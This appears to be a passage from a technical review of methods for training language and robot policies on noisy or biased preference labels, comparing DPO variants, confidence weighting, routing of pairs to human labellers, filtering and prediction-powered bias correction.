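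One likely reason the results differ is the choice of opponent. Gao and colleagues compared each model with its own starting point, so their win rates measure only what preference training added. Llama-3.2 may have beaten most of the HH reference answers before DPO began, and Nishimori and colleagues don't report its starting win rate. If it was 75%, flipping the labels removed about half of DPO's gain. The judge matters too. Gao and colleagues used the same reward model to make the labels and score the results, whereas GPT-4's judgments may depend on qualities that the labels don't capture, which would make label errors less visible.

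Longer training makes the damage worse. With 20% of the labels flipped, Mistral's win rate on summaries was 56.8% after one pass through the data and 48.6% after three. Llama-2's fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. With the original labels, a second pass raised Llama-2's win rate from 49.0% to 53.6%. The main results of Liang and colleagues seem to use the best pass of each run, which understates the harm. At 40% flips, for example, Mistral scored 49.6% in the main results but 44.6% after the third pass.

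Nishimori and colleagues trained a small network for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs of handwritten digit images, with labels that usually favoured the larger digit. Using the same logistic loss as DPO, the network's accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8% with no labels flipped to 58.3% with 40% flipped. If all digits were equally common, about 58.3% of the training labels were correct at that flip rate, and accuracy was within 2.5 points of the share of correct labels at every lower rate. The network seems to have carried nearly all of the label errors over to new pairs, although 10,000 labels should have been enough to average most of them out.

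### Remedies that use the flip rate

Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$ for the DPO loss on a label as given, so that $\ell(-m)$ is the loss if the label is reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

cDPO uses a soft label with the same probability for every pair. If the policy memorises a single label, cDPO stops its confidence at $1-\varepsilon$ rather than letting it approach certainty. But when many labels for similar pairs already average out, cDPO weakens the preference a second time. Suppose everyone prefers answer A and 40% of the labels are flipped. DPO settles at 60% for A, whereas cDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ settles at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

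Robust DPO (rDPO), from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the reversed loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a flip rate of 40%, the two weights are 0.6/0.2 = 3 and −0.4/0.2 = −2. In the DPO example at the start, the loss was 0.46 with the correct label and 1.01 with the wrong one. The rDPO loss is 3 × 0.46 − 2 × 1.01 = −0.64 if the label is correct and 3 × 1.01 − 2 × 0.46 = 2.11 if it is wrong. Since 60% of labels are correct, the average is 0.6 × (−0.64) + 0.4 × 2.11 = 0.46, the same as the DPO loss with the correct label.

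The drawback of rDPO is higher variance. The two possible losses are 0.55 apart under DPO and 2.75 apart under rDPO, five times as far, so the variance is 25 times as large. This is in line with the 25-fold increase in labels that the sample-size formula gives at this flip rate.

The correction can also encourage memorisation. For a single label at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the term $-2\ell(-m)$ keeps falling as the margin grows, so the loss has no lower bound. DPO's pull fades as the policy comes to agree with a label, but rDPO's never falls below twice DPO's maximum. This effect averages out across many comparable pairs, but the averaging does not protect a flexible model that fits each label separately.

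In their main test, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied both the labels and the final scores, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. They flipped 40% of the labels and gave rDPO the true flip rate. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO. The rDPO score matched that of DPO trained on clean labels. These conditions were close to ideal for rDPO, because the errors were purely random and their rate was known.

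### Remedies that discount contradicted labels

A different group of methods works without a known flip rate. Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses, for which the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add up to the same constant. One example is the sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, whose two values add up to 1. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the average loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-\beta m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(\beta m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-\beta m) + \varepsilon$$

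Flips only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the best policy stays the same. But that policy always picks the answer that most labels favor, whether the majority is 56% or 99%, so the strength of the preference is lost even when the labels are clean.

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, keeps a little of the DPO loss to soften this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\left[\ell(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-\beta m)\right]$$

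Liang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 14, so the sigmoid term dominates. Between rounds of training, ROPO also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and replaces some of them with new pairs in which an original answer is preferred to one the model has just written. In their own results, the new loss seems to have helped more than the filtering, which they call the most effective part. For Mistral on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the new loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding the new pairs lowered it to 87.7%.

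Dr. DPO, from Wu and colleagues, reweights the $N$ pairs in a batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\ell(m_i)/\beta'}\right)$$

A pair's weight is proportional to $e^{-\ell(m_i)/\beta'}$, so labels that the policy already agrees with count for more. In the paper's example, one pair has a loss of 0.1 and another, with a flipped label, has a loss of 1.0. With $\beta'$ at 0.1, their weights are about 2 and 0. The formula uses the weighting under which the labels look most likely, which is closer to a best case, although Wu and colleagues describe it as optimising for the worst case.

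At the default setting, $\beta' = 1$, Dr. DPO is almost the same method as the sigmoid loss. Since $e^{-\ell(m)}$ equals $\sigma(\beta m)$, the Dr. DPO loss is $-\log(1 - S)$, where $S$ is the average sigmoid loss. Minimising one loss therefore minimises the other, and in practice they differ only in the size of the step each batch produces. Because ROPO, Dr. DPO and the sigmoid loss are variations on one idea, their successes are not three independent findings.

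Like ROPO's weighting, all three can therefore suppress human labels that contradict what a biased critic has taught the policy. If such a policy assigns only a 5% probability to a human label being correct, DPO gives that label a weight of 0.95, while the sigmoid loss gives it a weight of 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05.

### Soft labels for individual pairs

A developer who has a soft label for each pair, with its own probability $p$, can put $p$ into cDPO in place of $1-\varepsilon$. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes scaling the margin instead:

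$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(2p-1)\,m\big)$$

When $p$ is 0.5, cDPO pushes the margin back to zero, while the pair has no effect under GDPO. When $p$ is 0.55, GDPO multiplies the margin by 0.1, so the pair has little influence. But GDPO's loss has no minimum for any $p$ above 0.5, so when a critic rates a pair as nearly tied, GDPO would slow the policy's drift towards certainty without stopping it.

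The paper reports that GDPO did better than cDPO when most labels were only moderately confident, and it uses a toy problem to explain why. The problem has 100 possible actions, and many training examples cluster around one with a low reward. cDPO learned the preferences accurately, but its policy still favoured the low-reward cluster. GDPO exaggerated the differences in reward and moved the policy to better actions.

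This is weak evidence against accurate soft labels. The policy in the toy problem multiplies each action's frequency in the data by $e^{r}$, which suits a developer who wants to stay fairly close to the data. A developer who cares more about reward can learn the preferences accurately and then use a smaller $\beta$.

### Where the remedies fail to beat DPO

On ordinary preference data, whether rDPO outperforms DPO depends on how many labels are wrong. Liang and colleagues tested six combinations of model and dataset. rDPO scored below DPO in all six without added flips, above it in three at 20% flips, and above it in all six at 40%. This would be expected if the correction adds variance at every noise level but removes enough bias to be worthwhile only at high ones. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern. Without added flips, rDPO scored 52.2% and DPO 54.4%, while at 40% flips, rDPO scored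 53.5% and DPO 49.0%.

Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO the true rate of added flips and still found no benefit. At 40% flips, rDPO scored 79.7% on HH and 55.2% on UltraFeedback, compared with 79.6% and 55.5% for DPO. A sign error could explain this. The printed rDPO formula adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, which would make rDPO a rescaled cDPO. The two methods did get identical scores on HH at 40% flips, but their scores differ slightly elsewhere, so the code may well have been correct.

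cDPO has the weakest record. Wu and colleagues found that it lowered the win rate by about 3 points both with and without 40% flips, and on Llama-2 13B it scored 53.5% against DPO's 59.1%. In Nishimori and colleagues' experiments it never beat DPO by more than 0.1 points. The double weakening of preferences may be the reason.

(Both Nishimori and Liang and their colleagues print cDPO with its two weights swapped. At a flip rate of zero, the printed version would train on fully reversed labels, yet Nishimori and colleagues report 84.3% for it there, almost the same as DPO. Their code was therefore probably right. It is harder to tell for Liang and colleagues, whose cDPO scores on UltraFeedback with Mistral are very low.)

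The sigmoid loss beat DPO at every flip rate on both of Nishimori and colleagues' datasets, by 1.3 to 5.8 points. The ramp loss, another symmetric loss, matched DPO on HH at 40% flips. Dr. DPO had the most impressive result. Its win rate rose from 56.7% without added flips to 61.7% with 40%, even though its accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. Flipping labels is unlikely to improve a model, so differences of about 5 points in this experiment, including DPO's 5.4-point drop, may be due to chance.

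Changing DPO's settings doesn't help much. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy did not offset the noise, and that more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made results worse. Wu and colleagues tried a weaker penalty, but it did not recover the performance achieved by training on clean labels either.

### Does the type of noise matter?

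Gao and colleagues tested three types of noise, namely random flips, Bradley-Terry errors and Gaussian errors in each answer's score. They conclude that the harm depends on the rate of noise and hardly at all on its type. However, none of these types favours any kind of answer. Even a non-zero mean in the Gaussian errors would shift both scores equally and cancel out. The experiment therefore didn't test errors like those of a judge that prefers long answers or a critic that undervalues slow movements.

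The comparison is also a weak test of whether the three types of noise have different effects. At 10% noise on the summaries, the Bradley-Terry labeller mislabels about 8% of pairs with a reward gap of 1 and almost none with a gap of 3. At 40% noise, the figures are 44% and 32%, which is fairly close to flipping every pair at the same rate. The types therefore differ most at low noise levels, which barely change the win rate, and become alike at the high levels that change it a lot.

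The type of label error affected whether filtering helped. The team used the gold reward model to calculate a confidence for each label and dropped pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the data but still improved the results for Bradley-Terry and Gaussian errors, because most of those errors were on close pairs. It did not improve the results for random flips, which are just as common on clear pairs. In practice, nobody has the gold reward model, and a developer who did could correct the labels instead. A biased judge's confidence would be a poor substitute, because the judge may assign high confidence to wrong labels.

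Nishimori and colleagues argue that symmetric losses can also handle one-sided errors, and give the example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over an older model's. Their lemma treats one-sided errors as equivalent to random flips at an average rate, because swapping the order of two answers reverses the label. This reasoning holds for an annotator who favours whichever answer comes first, provided the order is random, but not for one who favours a particular model.

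Suppose 60% of people prefer the older model's answer and the annotator reverses 40% of those preferences but none of the others. GPT-4's answer then wins 40% + 24% = 64% of the labels, and a symmetric loss trains the policy to assign probability 1 to that answer being better. The lemma would replace these errors with random flips at the same overall rate, 24%, and GPT-4's answer would then win only 45% of the labels. Both of the annotator's error rates, 0% and 40%, are below the lemma's assumed limit of 50%.

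### Two error rates in one pool

In all of these experiments a single flip rate or noise setting applies to the whole dataset. A pool of human and synthetic labels is likely to have at least two. Suppose 80% of people prefer A in each of many similar pairs. There are 1,000 human labels with a 10% flip rate and 3,000 synthetic ones with a 40% flip rate, all on different pairs. The average flip rate is 32.5%. rDPO's best-fitting preference probability is the share of labels favouring A, minus $\varepsilon$, divided by $1-2\varepsilon$:

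| | Human labels | Synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels favouring A | 74% | 56% |
| Corrected with the source's own rate | 80% | 80% |
| Corrected with the average rate | 119% | 67% |

With the average rate, rDPO corrects the synthetic labels too little and the human ones too much. The overcorrection implies a target probability of 119% for the human-labelled pairs, which is impossible to reach, so the loss on those pairs has no minimum and the policy drifts towards certainty. If every pair had labels from both sources in the same proportions, the two mistakes would cancel out. They won't cancel out in most mixed datasets, because developers use synthetic labels mainly for pairs that no person has judged.

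The remedy is to use a separate rate $\varepsilon_s$ for each source $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \frac{(1-\varepsilon_s)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon_s\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon_s}$$

The developer then has to estimate each rate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues didn't know the error rate of the original HH labels, so they tried four values and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. This is a reasonable way to tune a setting, but it measures label errors poorly because the held-out labels contain errors too.

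Even a correct error rate for each source is only an average over its pairs. A critic might mislabel 46% of its near-ties and almost none of its clear cases, so using one rate would correct the near-ties too little and the clear cases too much. Nishimori and colleagues leave noise that varies from pair to pair, called instance-dependent noise, to future work. A developer could estimate an error rate for each pair from the gap between the critic's Q-values, but would first have to measure how large the errors in those Q-values usually are.

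rDPO can do more harm than DPO when the labeller has a consistent bias. Suppose a critic mislabels every pair in which the slow movement is better, and these make up 40% of all pairs. It has the same error rate as a labeller who flips 40% of labels at random, so a developer who knows only the rate would apply the same weights of 3 and −2. But on the pairs the critic mislabels, no correct labels balance the wrong ones. DPO would pull the policy towards the wrong movement on these pairs with a weight of at most 1, while rDPO would do so with a weight between 2 and 3.

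## How much weight synthetic labels should get

A developer who suspects synthetic labels are biased can use them without correcting them and give each one less weight than a human label. How much less depends on the size of the bias and the number of human labels.

### The best weight for a single preference rate

The simplest case is estimating one number, the share of people who prefer the slow movement to the fast one. Suppose $n$ human labels give an unbiased estimate with variance $V_h$. Another $N$ synthetic labels give an estimate with variance $V_s$ that is off by $b$ on average. The developer takes a weighted average, with weight $w$ on the synthetic estimate and $1-w$ on the human one. If the two estimates err independently, the expected squared error is

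$$E(w) = (1-w)^2 V_h + w^2 (V_s + b^2)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

$$w^* = \frac{V_h}{V_h + V_s + b^2}$$

With 1,000 human labels, 9,000 synthetic ones and a variance of 0.25 per label (the value for an even split), $V_h$ is 0.00025 and $V_s$ is about 0.000028. Naive mixing gives the synthetic labels 90% of the weight because they make up 90% of the data.

| Bias of synthetic labels | Best synthetic weight | Squared error at the best weight (human labels alone = 1) | Squared error of naive mixing |
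|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 point | 66% | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 2 points | 37% | 0.63 | 1.4 |
| 5 points | 9% | 0.91 | 8.2 |
| 10 points | 2% | 0.98 | 33 |

Naive mixing is ideal when there is no bias, but at a bias of five points its squared error is about eight times that of human labels alone. It becomes worse than human labels alone once $b^2$ exceeds $V_h + V_s$, which here happens above a bias of 1.7 points.

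Collecting more synthetic labels reduces $V_s$ but not $b$, so no number of them can be worth more than $0.25/b^2$ human labels. That limit is 2,500 human labels at a bias of one percentage point and 100 at five. At five points, the 9,000 synthetic labels are worth about 99 human labels, so each should count about one ninety-first as much as a human label. Collecting a million synthetic labels would raise their best total weight only from 9.0% to 9.1%.

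### The bias is hard to measure

A simple estimate of $b$ is the synthetic average minus the human average. In *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022), Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues study the same problem in medicine, where researchers may want to supplement a small randomised trial with a large but possibly misleading observational dataset. They point out that estimating the bias is at least as hard as the original problem, because the difference contains all the random error of the human estimate and some from the synthetic one.

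In the example, the standard error of the estimated bias is 1.7 points. Naive mixing starts to do harm at the same level of bias, because both equal $\sqrt{V_h + V_s}$. Bias in the synthetic labels can therefore be large enough to make the result worse but still hard to detect from the human labels. If the true bias is one point, estimates within one standard error of it imply weights for the synthetic labels from 25% to 90%.

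No weighting rule can beat using human labels alone at every level of bias, but some rules limit the worst-case error. If the developer ignores the bias, the error can grow without limit. Oberst and colleagues show that including the estimated bias in the weighting formula keeps the worst-case error within a fixed multiple of the human-only error. When the bias is very large, the result is about as good as using human labels alone.

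The formula also changes if the synthetic labeller learned from the same human labels, because the two estimates then share errors. With covariance $C$ between them, the best weight is

$$w^* = \frac{V_h - C}{V_h + V_s + b^2 - 2C}$$

A reward model that merely reproduces the random errors in its training labels has $C$ close to $V_h$, so its labels should get almost no extra weight.

Developers who have pairs with both synthetic and human labels can use them to subtract the bias in the synthetic labels. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) found this correction most useful when the synthetic labels were furthest from human preferences.

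### From one rate to a policy

A policy has to learn many preference rates, and the bias in synthetic labels can differ from one to the next. Suppose these labels favour the fast movement five percentage points too often in half of all situations and five points too rarely in the other half. The best single weight for them is 9%, the same as for a constant five-point error, because the average squared bias is the same. A weight based on the average bias, which is zero, would be 90%. Comparing the overall win rates of human and synthetic labels would not reveal the errors, because they cancel out.

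Nobody knows what $n$, the number of human labels that effectively bear on a given comparison, should be either, because the network combines evidence from similar pairs. If $n$ is 100 instead of 1,000, the best synthetic weight at a five-point bias is 50% instead of 9%.

Minimising squared error is also an imperfect goal, because the formula can give synthetic labels too little weight when preferences are clear. If 80% of people prefer the slow movement and the synthetic labels put the figure at 75%, the policy will favour the slow movement at any weight. If the true figure is 52% and the synthetic one is 47%, naive mixing reverses the preference, though the mistake may not matter much when people are so evenly split.

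A weight changes what the policy learns only when fitting one label makes another harder to fit. If the policy can fit every pair separately, multiplying the DPO loss on a synthetic pair by 0.1 slows the policy's approach to that loss's minimum but does not move the minimum, as a soft label would. Low weights therefore help mainly where synthetic and human pairs depend on the same parameters, and they protect less against errors in the synthetic labels as training goes on.

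### Weighting by confidence

Most practical schemes give each pair its own weight and use some measure of confidence in place of the unknown bias. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use the labeller's own confidence. In their method, CW-PO, a small language model learns to score answers from a limited set of human labels and then labels the remaining pairs. A larger model trains on those synthetic labels, with the loss on each pair multiplied by

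$$C = 2\sigma(\text{score gap}) - 1$$

A gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, a gap of 0.8 gives 0.38 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91.

When the policy's margin is zero, this has the same gradient as a soft label with $p = \sigma(\text{score gap})$, but it keeps pushing the policy's preference probability towards 1, whereas the soft label stops pushing at $p$.

The labellers in the experiments had 125 million or 500 million parameters, and the policies had up to 14 billion. Each trained policy's score was the percentage of its answers that a separate reward model rated above those of its starting model, which had been trained only to imitate preferred answers. With 20% of the human labels, CW-PO scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for DPO trained on all of them. With 30%, CW-PO scored 1.0 to 12.3 points higher than DPO trained on all the human labels in seven of eight comparisons, and 2.0 points lower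 in the other.

CW-PO's labels may not be better than human ones. Each figure comes from a single run, so a lead of 0.6 points means little. The human-label runs also started from models trained to imitate answers that people preferred, while the CW-PO runs started from models trained to imitate answers that the small model preferred. If the first set of starting models was better, the policies trained on human labels faced stronger opponents.

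The comparison with unweighted synthetic labels has a different problem, because the older method also used a worse labeller. Its labeller agreed with human labels 54.9% of the time on average, while CW-PO's labeller agreed 64.8% of the time. A cleaner test kept CW-PO's labeller but changed the weight to $\sigma(\text{score gap})$, which ranges only from 0.5 to 1. The average score over three datasets fell from 72.7% to 69.4%, so reducing the weight of uncertain labels seems to help.

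CW-PO would fail with a labeller that is confidently wrong. Suppose it labels 80 pairs correctly with 60% confidence and 20 wrongly with 95% confidence. Without weights, the correct labels together count four times as much as the wrong ones. With CW-PO, the correct labels have a total weight of 16 and the wrong ones 18. Afzali and colleagues call their weight "well-calibrated" and note that it lies between 0 and 1, but calibration requires labels with 90% confidence to be right 90% of the time. The policy also trains on no human labels that could offset the errors. CW-PO therefore weights synthetic labels against one another but doesn't determine how much they should count against human labels.

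Confidence can also come from the policy being trained. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the policy's own margins to decide which labels to trust less. In a test with randomly flipped labels, 26–51% of the correction fell on flipped pairs, about twice the share expected by chance. The method matched the strongest recent alternative, PLC-DPO, which spreads its correction evenly over flipped and correct pairs. This suggests that finding the wrong labels may not be the main source of the benefit. Like ROPO, the method also tends to discount human labels that contradict a biased critic.

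### Choosing which pairs people label

Another approach is to use human labels where the synthetic ones are likely to be worst. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) build on HyPER in *Who Should We Listen to More?*. HyPER, a 2025 method by Miranda and colleagues, learns which pairs to send to people and which to a model. Ding, Gao and colleagues tested their version on simulated people with known preferences, revealing a stored label instead of asking a person.

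A 4-billion-parameter model first predicted the probability $p$ that a simulated person would prefer one answer to the other. Three other models made the same prediction, with an average of $\mu$. Each pair then received a score equal to the small model's expected squared error if $\mu$ is right:

$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2 = \mu(1-\mu) + (\mu-p)^2$$

The first term on the right measures how uncertain the other models' average prediction is. The second measures how far the small model is from that average, and plays much the same role as $b^2$ in the formula for the best weight. If the small model gives a probability of 95% and the others average 20%, the score is 0.72, compared with 0.25 for a pair on which every model gives 50%. A router that used only the small model's uncertainty would send the second pair to a person and keep the small model's confident but wrong label for the first.

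WAPA sent 20% of the pairs for true labels, giving some extra priority to a chosen group and to people whose preferences the small model predicted poorly. Ding and colleagues then trained a policy with DPO, using hard labels for those pairs and the small model's probabilities as soft labels for the other 80%. They measured how well the policy predicted preferences on new pairs. WAPA recovered 75–86% of the difference between training on synthetic labels alone and training on true labels alone. Choosing the pairs by the small model's uncertainty instead recovered 40–49%.

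Judging from the reported gains, the whole gap between synthetic and true labels was only about one or two points on a 100-point scale. In a small test with 13 human raters, the policy's answers had almost the same average rank (2.30) as answers from a policy trained on all the true labels (2.31), but the latter ranked first more often (38% of the time, against 27%).

Every pair had equal weight in the loss, but the two kinds of label did not have equal influence. When the margin is zero, the gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.5 for a hard label and 0.2 for a soft label of 0.7. If all the soft labels were 0.7 or 0.3, the 20% of pairs with true labels would supply 38% of the total initial gradient magnitude. Using soft labels for the synthetic pairs therefore shifts weight towards the human labels. The main experiments varied which pairs received true labels, but not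 the relative weight of the two sources.

This kind of routing can miss errors when the models share a bias. If all four overrate long answers, $\mu - p$ is close to zero on the pairs where people disagree with them. On the dataset of simulated people from Africa, WAPA achieved 56% of the improvement in label quality possible for a router with access to the true labels, compared with 25% for random selection. That is a useful gain, but it leaves many errors undetected. Also sending people some randomly chosen pairs would give a developer a chance to notice a shared bias.

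Routing can also divide comparisons between two synthetic labellers. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use a reward model for most comparisons and a language-model judge, which needs more compute, for the uncertain ones. The judge could not correct wrong labels that the reward model was certain about, because it would not see those comparisons.

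### Filtering

Filtering gives each pair a weight of either 0 or 1. Afzali and colleagues compared CW-PO with training only on the 30% or 40% of pairs with the largest score gaps. CW-PO beat the better of these two filters by 0.6 to 10.6 points on all three datasets with both model families. The best cut-off also differed between datasets, and a strict one can leave too little data.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite, keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps. They measure the gap with a model already trained on preferences, comparing how much that training raised the probability of the preferred answer and of the rejected one. With 10% of the data, their method beat training on the full dataset in more than two thirds of cases. They argue that pairs with small gaps are difficult and produce larger gradients,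 so the model learns more from them.

Both results can be right because the gaps mean different things. In CW-PO, the model that measures the gap also chose the label, so a small gap means the label is unreliable. Qi and colleagues score existing labels, so their gap is negative when the scoring model contradicts the label. They rank the pairs with the most negative gaps first, which makes sense if the labels are mostly right and the scoring model is wrong on those pairs.

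With noisier labels, the same filter would select many wrong ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the scoring model independently picks the truly better answer 90% of the time. It will contradict 90 of the wrong labels and 90 of the correct ones. If the filter keeps the 100 labels with the most negative gaps, about half of them would be wrong.

A filter's value also depends on the quality of the scoring model. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) compared keeping data with large reward gaps to keeping prompts whose possible answers differ most in how strongly they would be preferred. The second method did better, and its lead grew when a less reliable one-billion-parameter reward model did the scoring.

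Filtering a mixed dataset can unintentionally change the ratio of human to synthetic labels. If the scoring model resembles the synthetic labeller, keeping only pairs where it scores the preferred response well above the rejected one removes the human labels that contradict the labeller. Keeping only the pairs with the lowest gaps, including negative ones, retains mainly those human labels. Developers should therefore check how many labels from each source remain after filtering.

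### Weighting a critic's labels

No published study appears to compare different weights for Q-derived and human labels. Khorasani and colleagues used 256 synthetic pairs per step in DFA. If a developer added 32 human pairs and counted every pair equally, the synthetic pairs would have 89% of the weight. Reducing their share to 9% would mean weighting each synthetic pair at about 0.012, if each human pair kept a weight of 1.

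One option is to apply CW-PO's formula to the gap between two Q-values, but the resulting weight doesn't reflect how accurate the critic is. The coffee robot's gap of 0.8 would get a weight of 0.38 whether the critic was good or bad. The weight also depends on the scale of the rewards, as a probabilistic label does.

The earlier model of critic errors suggests a better rule. If the error in an estimated gap $d$ has mean zero and standard deviation $t$, and all true gaps were equally plausible beforehand, the label is correct with probability $\Phi(d/t)$. The corresponding weight is

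$$2\,\Phi(d/t) - 1$$

For a gap of 0.8, this gives 0.95 if $t$ is 0.4 and 0.16 if $t$ is 4. Multiplying the rewards by ten does not change the result, because $d$ and $t$ both grow tenfold.

A developer can estimate $t$ by training several critics and measuring how much they disagree about the gap between the two actions' values. Suppose four critics give the fast movement values of 8.1, 12.1, 5.1 and 9.1, and the slow one 7.3, 11.2, 4.5 and 8.1. The values for each action have a standard deviation of nearly 3. But the gaps are 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0, with a standard deviation of only 0.17, so the label should get a weight close to 1. Treating the errors for the two actions as independent would give it a weight of about 0.16.

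Two existing algorithms use disagreement among critics in related ways, though neither weights preference labels:

- *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (2024) combines a learned policy with a controller designed in advance. The learned policy gets more control when the critics' predictions agree and less when they don't, within fixed limits. Its influence can therefore grow as the critics improve. The measure of agreement is the spread of the predicted values, which may be large even when the critics rank actions consistently.
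- *vMFER* (2024) looks at the direction in which each critic would change an action to improve it. It places less confidence in stored experiences where those directions conflict. An error that raises a critic's values for all actions equally doesn't affect the direction, so this measure is closer to what a preference label needs.

Agreement among critics shows only that their random errors are small. If the reward leaves out spills, the critics would still agree on pairs where people object to a spill, and a weight based only on disagreement would approach 1 for those synthetic labels.

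The missing spill penalty limits how far the critic's weight should rise during training. Suppose it biases the synthetic preference rate by three points, and the critic's own errors add ten points early on. With the same numbers of labels as before, the best synthetic weight is about 1.5% at first. Even if the critic becomes perfect, the best weight rises only to 21%. Comparing the critic's labels with simulated returns would measure the critic's improvement but not the remaining three-point bias, which can be detected only with human labels.

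A biased critic may be wrong more often than right on some kinds of pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a loss that could help. A label's weight falls to zero when its estimated chance of being flipped reaches 50%, and above that the loss generally trains towards the opposite label. It would need a good estimate of the error rate for each kind of pair, because a bad estimate could make it train against correct labels.

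### When human corrections always count as good

The company Physical Intelligence uses a simpler rule for combining human and synthetic labels on real robots. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model that learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections by people who take over during those attempts. Its training data uses text tags that mark each action as positive or negative, not preference pairs. The policy learns to imitate actions given their tags, and at run time it receives the positive tag.

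Most of the tags come from a value function, which predicts how many more steps the robot will need to finish the task, with a large penalty for failure. If it predicts 200 steps now and 130 after the next 50, the robot is 20 steps ahead of the original prediction. The action gets a positive tag if this gain exceeds a threshold, which the team usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own actions qualified.

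Human corrections are always labeled positive, whatever the value function predicts. Suppose the value function predicts 200 more steps when a person takes over. The person moves carefully, and after 50 steps it predicts another 170. The robot is now 20 steps behind the original prediction, so the value function alone might label the correction negative. The override keeps a measure based on speed and success from rejecting careful movement, as in the coffee example. However, it also labels clumsy or needlessly slow corrections positive. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee corrections of consistent quality and that corrections do little to improve speed.

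The rule does not apply to all human data. During the first stage of training, the value function also labels human demonstrations, only about 30% of them as positive. The team then trains the model on demonstrations of a particular task and labels them all positive, which gave slightly better results.

Adding data from the robot's own attempts and from corrections to its training more than doubled its successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry. However, none of the main experiments isolates the effect of always trusting corrections. Without any corrections, the robot completed 50% more items per hour in a simpler laundry task after two rounds of training, and in another task it learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) has since adapted the method to humanoid robots in shops, with a value function that learns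 from the robots' own attempts and from human demonstrations and corrections.

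## Using human labels to correct synthetic ones

Giving synthetic labels less weight limits the harm their bias can do but doesn't remove the bias. A developer can instead try to remove it by running the synthetic labeller on pairs that people have already judged, measuring how far its labels differ from the human ones, and subtracting that difference from its labels on the other pairs.

Suppose a synthetic labeller favours action A in 60% of a pool of 9,000 similar pairs. People have judged another 1,000 pairs, drawn at random from the same source, and favoured A in 50% of them. The synthetic labeller favours A in 62% of those 1,000 pairs, which is 12 points too often. Subtracting 12 points from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 48%. Pooling all 10,000 labels without this correction gives 59%, because 90% of them are synthetic.

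Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed this for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. With $Y_i$ equal to 1 if a person prefers A in pair $i$, and $f_i$ equal to 1 if the synthetic labeller does, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

The first sum runs over the synthetic pool and the second over the human-labelled pairs.

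The labeller favours A on 62% of the human-labelled pairs and 60% of the pool, which suggests that the random draw included slightly too many pairs in which A looks good. The estimate therefore subtracts two percentage points from the 50% that people reported, giving 48%. The human labels set the overall level, and the synthetic labels only adjust for chance differences between the sample and the pool.

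The result is right on average however biased the labeller is, because the labeller's average is expected to be the same on both sets of pairs, so its bias cancels out. This requires two conditions, both of which cause problems later: the human-labelled pairs must be a random sample of the same kind of pairs as the pool, and the labeller must not have learned from those particular human labels.

### When the correction adds more noise than it removes

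The difference $Y_i - f_i$ is zero when the two labels agree and plus or minus one when they don't. If the disagreements fall equally in both directions, the variance of this difference is the disagreement rate $d$. A human label has a variance of 0.25 when people are evenly split. With a very large synthetic pool, full correction is therefore noisier than using only the human labels once $d$ exceeds 25%. With 9,000 synthetic labels and 1,000 human ones, the threshold is about 22%, because a pool of that size adds some noise.

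Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by applying only part of the correction:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{pool}} - \bar f_{\text{human}}\right)$$

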